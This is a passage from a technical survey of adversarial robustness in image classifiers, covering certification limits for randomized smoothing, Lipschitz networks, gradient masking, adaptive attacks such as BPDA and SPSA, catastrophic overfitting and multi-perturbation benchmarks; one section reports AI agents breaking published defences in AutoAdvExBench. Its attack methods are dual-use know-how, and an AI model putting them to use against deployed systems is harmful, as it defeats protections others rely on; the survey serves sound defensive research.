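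Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption of independence. For the vote to be safe with every base classifier, noise around the original image must be hard to distinguish from noise around any allowed shift of it, because otherwise some base classifier could tell the two apart and flip the vote. The box has corners in many mutually perpendicular directions, each at distance $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, and the noise has to be wide enough to hide a shift to any of them. For at least 99% of pixel values, the variance of the noise must therefore grow in proportion to $d$. They conclude that certifying an $\ell_2$ ball and dividing its radius by $\sqrt{d}$ is almost the best that smoothing can do.

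Yang and colleagues even let the noise differ from image to image. They required only that two images remain distinguishable after smoothing if they differ by the full range in at least one pixel value. The certifiable $\ell_\infty$ radius still shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

These theorems describe how the radius shrinks as dimension grows, but their constants are too loose to settle the usual case. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a 99% share, the general bound of Kumar and colleagues comes to 8.1/255 on CIFAR-10, so it doesn't rule out a certificate for the 8/255 box. Larger images aren't necessarily worse off, because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, an image at higher resolution tolerates more noise before its content disappears. If doubling the width and height adds no new detail, averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise, so $\sigma$ can double, which exactly offsets the doubling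 of $\sqrt{d}$. The limits are most restrictive when the extra pixels carry detail that the classifier needs.

All three results also assume that the certificate uses only the vote shares, so it must hold for every base classifier with those shares, including one that just adds up pixels. Using more information about the base classifier could give a larger radius. Yang and colleagues mention an existing algorithm that does this with additional statistics of the base classifier's answers, but it is about 100 times slower. Their proof covers only two classes, and they leave open whether a method designed for many classes could do better. The limit still applies to current methods, which compare only the two leading labels. A smoothed classifier may be robust to $\ell_\infty$ changes even though its vote shares alone can't prove it.

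### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Another kind of certificate uses knowledge of the network's internals. A function has Lipschitz constant $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the distance its input moves. If a two-label classifier decides by the sign of a score $f(x)$ with Lipschitz constant $K$, the sign can't change within a distance of $|f(x)|/K$ from $x$. With more labels, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii found by comparing the top-scoring label with each other label.

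Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound for the whole network, but for ordinary networks this bound is so loose that the certified radius is almost zero. Building every layer so that it cannot stretch distances solves this problem. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Its other layers shift features between neighbouring positions or take absolute values. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1, and one pass through it gives both the label and the certificate. The method needs no sampling, never abstains and cannot give a wrong radius, and the certificate applies to the network itself.

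Smoothing has also improved, mostly because of better base classifiers. In denoised smoothing, a diffusion model (a generative network trained to remove noise) cleans each noisy copy before an off-the-shelf classifier labels it. The theorem still applies because the two networks together count as the base classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for this method with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table compares some of these results with those of the largest LipNeXt networks. All radii are $\ell_2$ distances.

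| Classifier | Dataset | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing, $\sigma = 0.25$ | CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 57.0% at 0.5 |
| Denoised smoothing, $\sigma = 0.5$ | CIFAR-10 | 73.5% | 49.5% at 0.5; 28.6% at 1 |
| LipNeXt, trained with synthetic images | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% at 0.14; 55.8% at 0.42 |
| Denoised smoothing, $\sigma = 0.5$ | ImageNet | 74.4% | 64.4% at 0.5; 52.4% at 1 |
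| LipNeXt, trained for a small radius | ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% at 0.14 |
| LipNeXt, trained for a large radius | ImageNet | 41.0% | 22.4% at 1 |

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt at radius 1 and has far higher standard accuracy. The two methods are closer on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy can't rise with the radius, so smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$ must certify at least 57.0% of images at radius 0.42, slightly more than LipNeXt. However, LipNeXt's standard accuracy is 6 percentage points higher.

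On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised standard accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues found that further increases in network size raised standard accuracy but lowered certified accuracy until they added synthetic training images, which suggests that a shortage of data partly caused the drop.

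For smoothing, the conflict between small and large radii comes from using one noise level for every image. Sun and colleagues instead choose a noise level for each image by one vote, then choose the label by a second vote at that level. The certified radius is the smaller of the radii from the two votes. The proof works because the noise level only has to stay constant within the certified ball. On CIFAR-10, this method gave 70.5% standard accuracy and 45.3% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. At that radius, it did better than an earlier adaptive method (39.2%) but worse than plain smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$. On ImageNet, plain smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ did better at every reported radius up to 1.5. Adapting the noise is a useful compromise when a range of radii matters, but it has not removed the conflict.

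No result here comes close to certifying the 8/255 box on CIFAR-10 through an $\ell_2$ ball. At radius 1.75, just beyond the box's corners, the best certified accuracy that Sun and colleagues report is 8.8%.

### Settling for most perturbations

Some researchers aim instead for probabilistic robustness, the probability that a classifier gives the right label after a random perturbation from a stated distribution. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) develops a version that balances average and worst-case performance. One way is to minimise the average loss over the worst few per cent of random perturbations. A share of 100% gives ordinary training on noise, and as the share shrinks towards zero, the method approaches training on the worst case.

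In the PRBench comparison, Zhang and colleagues found that methods aimed at probabilistic robustness, the weaker goal, had better standard accuracy than adversarial training and generalized better from training images to test images. But these methods may give no protection against an attacker, as their noise-trained network showed. Even at a probabilistic robustness of 99.9999%, one perturbation in a million still fools the classifier, and an attack may find it by following the gradient instead of searching at random. A high score is good evidence that a classifier will withstand sensor noise and similar accidents, provided that the noise in use resembles the noise in the test.

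*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) is the most direct recent attempt to improve probabilistic robustness without giving up adversarial training. The method finds harmful perturbations by taking gradient steps with added noise, then gives less weight to the examples with the highest loss so that extreme cases don't dominate training. The paper compares it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. MART, in the third row, is a variant of adversarial training that puts extra emphasis on misclassified examples.

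| Training method | Standard accuracy | Measured robust accuracy (PGD) | Probabilistic robustness (largest noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 77.0% |
| MART | 78.6% | 51.3% | 78.3% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.4% | 32.5% | 80.6% |

Compared with PGD training, the new method gained 3.6 points of probabilistic robustness and lost 13.3 points of measured robust accuracy. Standard accuracy barely changed, so the weaker goal brought almost none of the improvement in accuracy that is supposed to be its main advantage. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, probabilistic robustness rose much more with the same network, from 46.9% to 59.8%. Measured robust accuracy fell from 22.5% to 17.5%, and standard accuracy fell by a point.

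They also added only the new weighting to ordinary PGD training, on two datasets with two networks each. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, standard accuracy, measured robust accuracy and probabilistic robustness at the largest noise level all improved by between half a point and one point. In each of the other three cases, at least one of these measures got worse.

A classifier with high probabilistic robustness to Gaussian noise can also serve as the base classifier for a vote over noisy copies of an image. Suppose it labels 99% of the copies correctly at $\sigma = 0.25$. This reveals little about the worst case for a single run of the network, but with enough copies to confirm the 99%, it is sufficient to certify the vote out to a radius of almost 0.58. The vote requires running the network thousands of times.

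## Why do defences that resist many attacks fall to a stronger one?

Because the error rate under an attack is only a lower bound on the adversarial risk, a high score may reflect a strong classifier or a weak search. Uesato and colleagues define a classifier's obscurity to an attack $a$ as its true adversarial risk minus the risk measured with that attack:

$$\text{obscurity}(\theta, a) = \text{risk}(\theta) - \text{risk}_a(\theta).$$

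In the earlier example of 100 images, robust accuracy was 60% and accuracy under the attack was 75%, so the obscurity was 15 percentage points. For a large network, nobody knows the true risk, so nobody can compute the obscurity, but a stronger attack gives a minimum for it. If accuracy is 75% under the old attack and 10% under a new one, the obscurity to the old attack is at least 65 points.

Testing a defence with more attacks helps only if the attacks fail for different reasons. Suppose that every image has a harmful perturbation nearby and that each of ten attacks misses it on 30% of images. If the misses were independent, all ten would miss on only about 6 images in a million. If all ten follow the same misleading gradient, they may miss on the same 30% of images, in which case the last nine add nothing.

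The guided denoiser is a network that cleans an image before a classifier labels it. It won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks, but the attackers had no access to the defended classifier and didn't know which defence it used. When Uesato and colleagues ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%.

### How a search fails while the errors remain

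Gradient masking is the general term for anything that makes the gradient of the loss useless to an attacker without removing the harmful perturbations.

A defence can resist PGD, a gradient-based attack, merely because of numerical rounding. In the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, each wrong label has a weight equal to its probability. If the correct label's score leads another label's by 10, that label's probability is at most about 0.00005, which is still usable. Multiplying all the scores by 20 does not change any decision or move the boundary, but it raises the lead to 200 and lowers the wrong label's probability to about $10^{-87}$. The usual 32-bit number format can't hold a positive number that small, so the computer stores zero. When this happens for every wrong label, the whole gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point.

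Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same problem in classifiers trained on voting data, although nobody had tried to hide the gradient.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can break the gradient, and how an attacker can get around each.

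Some defences include a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves this code unchanged, so the derivative is zero, although a larger change within the budget can still alter the code and cause a misclassification. An attacker can get around this by running the real defence forwards but substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the step's output closely resembles its input, as with JPEG compression, the attacker can compute the gradient as if the two were identical.

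Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing and padding each image at random before classifying it. An attacker can use the gradient for one random draw to fool the classifier on that draw, but the next draw may need a different change to the image. Attackers solve this by averaging the gradient over many draws. The designers of the resizing defence had considered an attack over many more random patterns "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

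Gradients can also vanish or explode in defences that process an image through a very long chain of computations. One example is PixelDefend, which makes an image more probable under a generative model before classifying it. Uesato and colleagues used an attack, SPSA, that doesn't need gradients. It nudges all the pixel values up or down at random, measures how the classifier's scores change, and averages many such measurements to estimate which way to change the image. It is much slower than PGD but works on any classifier whose scores the attacker can read.

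### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

Uesato and colleagues retested five defences in 2018. The table gives the robust accuracy they measured when they repeated the original kind of test and when they used stronger attacks.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Original kind of test | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | under 10% |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
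| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | under 1% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | just under 47% |

Of the defences tested, only adversarial training held up. Used alone, SPSA did worse than PGD against the adversarially trained network. It left 51% of images correctly labelled and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images.

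Athalye and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the same year with different attacks. They examined nine defences without certificates from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on broken gradients, and the new attacks defeated six completely and one partially. PixelDefend's accuracy fell to 9% under BPDA, close to the SPSA result, so the defence barely works against two quite different attacks. The two defences that did not rely on broken gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

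These results made adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of a finished defence, the standard test. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence and found that most added no robustness.

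The attacks that worked in 2020 used only well-known tools, and all were simpler than the attacks in the original papers. Designers had often tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without adapting it. Many had also maximised what Tramèr and colleagues call an inconsistent loss, where a higher value doesn't necessarily mean a better attack. Even a perfect search for the highest loss can then fail to find an attack that works.

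An experiment by Uesato and colleagues shows how much the choice of loss matters. When PGD maximised only the classifier's error, a detector that flagged unlikely images caught 99.7% of the adversarial examples, while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary images. The detector caught none after the researchers changed the loss so that PGD also made the images look likely.

### Training against a weak attack

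A weak attack is more harmful in adversarial training than in testing, because the network can learn to resist only that attack. Athalye and colleagues saw this with thermometer encoding. Its designers had combined it with adversarial training, using their own attack, and reported 80% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

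The failure can also happen suddenly. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tried to speed up adversarial training by using a single FGSM step instead of several PGD steps. They found that robustness to PGD sometimes collapsed partway through training, and named this catastrophic overfitting. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD.

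| Attack used in training | Standard accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Standard accuracy does not show which networks have collapsed, and accuracy under FGSM is misleading because it rises when a network collapses. In one run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

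Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at the one corner of the box that FGSM reaches, and there are two ways to do that. The network can become robust across the whole box, or its loss can bend so that the gradient at the original image leads to a harmless corner. As a simplified example, suppose that the loss at a distance $t$ along the FGSM direction is

$$L(t) = L_0 + 4h\,\frac{t(\epsilon - t)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

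The loss rises by $h$ halfway to the edge of the box and returns to $L_0$ at $t = \epsilon$. FGSM jumps straight to the edge, so it finds no increase however large $h$ is, while PGD takes small steps and climbs towards the peak.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending by comparing the gradient's direction at an image with its direction at a random point in the box. The average cosine between the two, which is 1 if the gradient never turns, dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. They also reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

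They also disputed Wong and colleagues' claim that a random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Forcing every PGD training example into a corner of the box removed that variety but barely changed robustness (50.6%, compared with 50.5%). A random start does shorten the average perturbation, to the equivalent of a step of about 7/255, and the gradient is a better guide over shorter distances. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start worked about as well (45.4%, compared with 45.6%), provided that training stopped before any collapse. With the recommended random start and step size, training still collapsed to 0% at a budget of 10/255. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, at larger budgets. Adding a penalty for changes in the gradient's direction prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

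Curvature in the loss explains why FGSM stops working, but not why further training fails to repair the damage. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) traces that failure to the network's parameters. Pan kept a running average of the parameters, and the network with these averaged parameters stayed robust while the trained network collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged parameters to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Because the training loss is almost flat in that direction, training does little to reverse the drift.

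Pan's remedy is to test the network with ten-step PGD after every epoch and reset its parameters to their running average if robustness drops. Without the resets, the base method, an improved form of one-step training, collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With them it never collapsed, and it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The remedy depends on detecting the collapse with an attack stronger than the one used in training, and three-step PGD is not always strong enough. During a collapse in plain FGSM training, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network.

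The cause is not fully settled. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) groups the collapse with backdoor attacks, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. The comparison is plausible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label. A network that learned to use this information would do well on FGSM examples without being robust to other attacks.

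### What AutoAttack standardised

Before 2020, researchers usually chose the attack settings for testing their own defences, and a bad choice made a defence look more robust than it was. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack removed most of that freedom by running four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as correctly labelled only if all four fail, which is stricter than reporting accuracy under the most successful attack. If two attacks fool a classifier on separate sets of 40 images out of 100, its accuracy is 60% against either attack alone but 20% against both.

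Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and continues from the best point so far. One version maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (a logit is a label's score):

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct label, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 20 multiplies both the numerator and denominator by 20, which leaves the loss unchanged, so this kind of masking no longer works. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target nine wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000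 random changes per image.

The new loss made more difference than the automatic step size. Across 43 classifiers trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, average accuracy was 54.8% under the best ordinary PGD attack with the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the new one. In the full evaluation, which covered more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

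Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the ultimate attack. Three of its four attacks need gradients, so when a defence masks them, the test depends mostly on the fourth, which makes 5,000 random trials. Auto-PGD lost to ordinary PGD mainly on classifiers with masked gradients, where very large fixed steps worked better. The new loss also needs a third-highest score, which a classifier with only two labels doesn't have. *Busting the Paper Ballot* had to modify the loss for this reason or a closely related one. Because the test is fixed and public, a designer can also keep adjusting a defence until these attacks fail. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists each defence's best known accuracy next to its AutoAttack score, so that a later, stronger attack can correct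 the estimate.

### Recent failures and automated attacks

Wrong gradients are still a common cause of inflated scores. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that the standard code for defences that use a diffusion model to clean an image over many steps before classification computed incorrect gradients through those steps. Researchers have since released a corrected version. Certificates for denoised smoothing are not affected, because they rely on counting votes. The review also covers work showing that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings, so that tests overstate its robustness. The review concludes that no single procedure yet handles all types of defence.

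Some purification defences have held up better. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compression model clearly masked its gradients and failed under adaptive attacks. Two models that produce more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy. Against one of these, attacks using the true gradients usually worked best, which suggests that masking was not its main protection. At a budget of 16/255, however, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, which is a sign of some masking.

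A flawed test can be very easy to expose. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated a defence from a leading security conference with 92% standard accuracy. When he ran the designers' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that improves accuracy is moving in the wrong direction, so he changed one character in the code to reverse it, and accuracy fell to 5%.

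Language models have weakened the claim by Tramèr and colleagues (2020) that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each one has to fit its target. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a training course. They gave AI agents the description and code of each defence and asked for adversarial examples that would beat it. In the final version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, although the two were almost level on the simplified ones.

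Those results date from mid-2025, and today's much stronger models could probably break more. An agent's success in the benchmark is not conclusive evidence against a defence, since some of the implementations were simplified or poorly tuned. Its failure is even weaker evidence that the defence is robust, because the agent may not have got the research code to work.

### Evidence short of a proof

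Without a certificate, the best evidence for a defence is that capable people who knew exactly how it works have tried hard to break it and failed. Their attack should target the whole defence, including any cleaning or detection step, and maximise a loss that corresponds to an error. It should run until extra steps and restarts no longer lower the accuracy. Athalye and colleagues add that limiting the attacker's computing time is not meaningful, because a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

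They also list five signs that an attack isn't working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- Accuracy stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

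Any of these signs is a good reason to distrust a score, but their absence is only weak evidence that the score is right. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test for masked gradients, although some defences with masked gradients show none of the signs. Croce and Hein also found badly overestimated robustness in papers that had tried to follow published testing guidelines.

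Adversarial training with PGD has the strongest record by these standards. It showed none of the five signs when its designers tested for them, and a search without gradients found almost nothing that PGD had missed. Restarting PGD from different random points leads to similar losses, which would be unlikely if much worse perturbations were easy to reach. Uesato and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that PGD comes close to the worst case in networks small enough for an exact calculation, but nobody can do that calculation for the large networks at the top of the leaderboards.

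## Does robustness to one kind of perturbation carry over to others?

Adversarial training's good results come mostly from tests on the kind of perturbation used in training, usually changes inside one $\ell_\infty$ box. Robustness inside that box guarantees little about other kinds of perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the 8/255 box contains all $\ell_2$ changes only up to a length of 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. In the other direction, the largest $\ell_\infty$ box that fits inside the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.5 is 2.3/255. Any further robustness depends on what the network has learned, so researchers have to measure it.

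If a classifier may face several kinds of perturbation, the allowed set is the union of their sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, distinguish two risks:

$$R_{\max} = R(S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n), \qquad R_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(S_i).$$

Here $R(S)$ is the error rate when an attacker picks the worst member of $S$ for each image. An attacker who knows several methods will use whichever works on each image, so $R_{\max}$ is the relevant risk for security. The average does not show whether different kinds of perturbation fool the classifier on the same images. If two kinds each succeed on 30% of images, average accuracy is 70%, but accuracy against an attacker who can use either can be as low as 40%.

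### Two kinds of robustness that conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can be robust to two particular kinds of perturbation at once. They used an artificial data distribution devised by Tsipras and colleagues. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ (at least one half) and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are normally distributed with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\alpha = 3$, $\eta$ is only 0.054, so each of these features is almost pure noise, but the sign of their sum equals $y$ 99.9% of the time.

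A classifier that uses only $x_0$ withstands any $\ell_\infty$ change smaller than 1, but an attacker can reverse its answer by changing $x_0$ by 2, which is small in the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute changes). A classifier that uses the sum of the other features withstands $\ell_1$ changes of up to about 166 on a typical input, but fails if every feature moves by $2\eta$, or about 0.11.

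Every classifier faces this problem. If an attacker lowers the $d$ weak features of an input with label +1 by $2\eta$ each, $x_0$ still follows the pattern for +1, but the other features follow the pattern for −1. Flipping the sign of $x_0$ in an input with label −1 produces exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other. The accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and the average error rate against the full $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ sets is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

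A second theorem shows nearly the same conflict between $\ell_\infty$ changes and small rotations and shifts. Both results depend on the perturbation budgets, and Tramèr and Boneh note that with other settings the same data source allows robustness to both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes. They also stress that real images are far more complex than this data, so the theorems show how a conflict can arise but don't prove that photographs must have one.

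### What training against several kinds costs

Tramèr and Boneh tested whether real networks show the conflict by running every attack on each training image and training on the perturbed version with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, they limited perturbations to an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 4/255 or an $\ell_1$ norm of about 7.8.

| Trained against | Standard accuracy | Under $\ell_\infty$ attack | Under $\ell_1$ attacks | Under the worst for each image |
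|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Without any conflict, one network could have reached 66.2% in the last column, but the network trained against both fell about 5 points short. Some of this modest loss may come from a shortage of data, since the network reached 100% accuracy on its training images.

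On MNIST the drop in accuracy was much larger. Networks trained against one attack type each scored 91.1% against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 78.5% against $\ell_1$ and 71.8% against $\ell_2$, but a network trained against all three scored 52.4% on the union. Part of the reason was gradient masking. The network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ changes kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget, but only 14.0% under an attack that uses no gradients. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and an $\ell_2$ attack can push a few of them past 0.3, but the gradient at 0 does not indicate which ones to change. The jointly trained network also learned to ignore small pixel values, so training with PGD can itself produce masked gradients.

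An attacker can also mix kinds of perturbation, for example by using half of each budget on the same image. Against a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded changes is no more effective than using the stronger one alone, because the effect on the score is a weighted average of the two separate effects. Nearly the same was true of CIFAR-10 networks, where mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, even though both networks had trained on both kinds. This is probably because a small rotation already does much of the harm of a large one, which leaves most of the budget for $\ell_\infty$ changes.

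Later work has made robustness to several norms easier to pursue. According to *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Croce and Hein showed that certificates for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ together yield a certificate for every $\ell_p$ norm, and proposed fine-tuning networks on attacks in only those two norms. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights to an existing multi-norm method, and reports the best accuracy so far on the union of $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ changes for CIFAR-10 at two sets of budgets. All of these methods assume that the defender knows in advance which perturbations to defend against.

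### Perturbations unseen in training

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a test for defenders who do not know the attack in advance. Its six attacks are $\ell_1$ changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG compression coefficients, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The fog and snow are designed to cause errors. The snow attack, for example, adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes, and light adversarial snow misleads classifiers more than heavy random snow does.

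They trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and scored each one against each attack at six strengths. A score of 100 means the network was as accurate as the best networks trained on that attack.

| $\ell_\infty$ training budget | Standard accuracy | $\ell_\infty$ score | Mean score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
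| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Since the $\ell_\infty$ score covers budgets from 1/255 to 32/255, it also measures transfer to larger budgets of the same kind. Training at 1/255 gave less than half of the achievable accuracy across that range. For unseen kinds of perturbation, a little adversarial training helped a lot, but increasing the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on them while raising the $\ell_\infty$ score. Someone who tested only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would have picked the network trained at 16/255 and missed the decline.

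Training on $\ell_2$ changes carried over better, with a mean score of up to 50.7. Adding $\ell_\infty$ changes to the training doubled the computation and raised the score to 50.9. Kang and colleagues also tried AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits rather than on attacks. It raised a network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved standard accuracy.

The results look much worse when the measure is the worst attack instead of the mean. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. They scored each network on each attack by dividing its accuracy by that of a small network trained on that attack. The best average score was 67.76 out of 100, but the best score on a network's own worst attack was 3.30, and every network did worse than random guessing on its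 worst attack. This measure picks one worst attack for the whole test set. Picking the worst for each image, as the union requires, could only lower the accuracy. Attacks that move pixels around, such as elastic warping, were generally the hardest to resist. Training for more epochs raised the average score but lowered the worst-attack score.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison, covering 706 networks, in *OODRobustBench*. Their six attacks not seen in training include a larger budget, a different norm, colour changes and spatial distortions. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest measured robust accuracy on its training perturbation scored 70.8% on that perturbation but averaged 35.8% on the unseen attacks. Another network scored only 53.8% on the training perturbation but averaged 46.2% on the unseen attacks, which moved it from 70th place to third in the overall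 ranking.

More recent work has looked for training choices that improve the transfer. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six small datasets using only $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 4/255, then also tested them on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks and common corruptions. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, ahead of the more popular attention-based designs. Adversarial pretraining was clearly best only when little computation was available for fine-tuning. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries* instead updates the classifier as new attacks appear, on the assumption that the first version will not resist them all.

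### Noise, blur and fog

Ford and colleagues compared three CIFAR-10 networks on the natural corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. The table gives some of the accuracies, averaged over five severity levels.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise ($\sigma = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
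| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | 74.2% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
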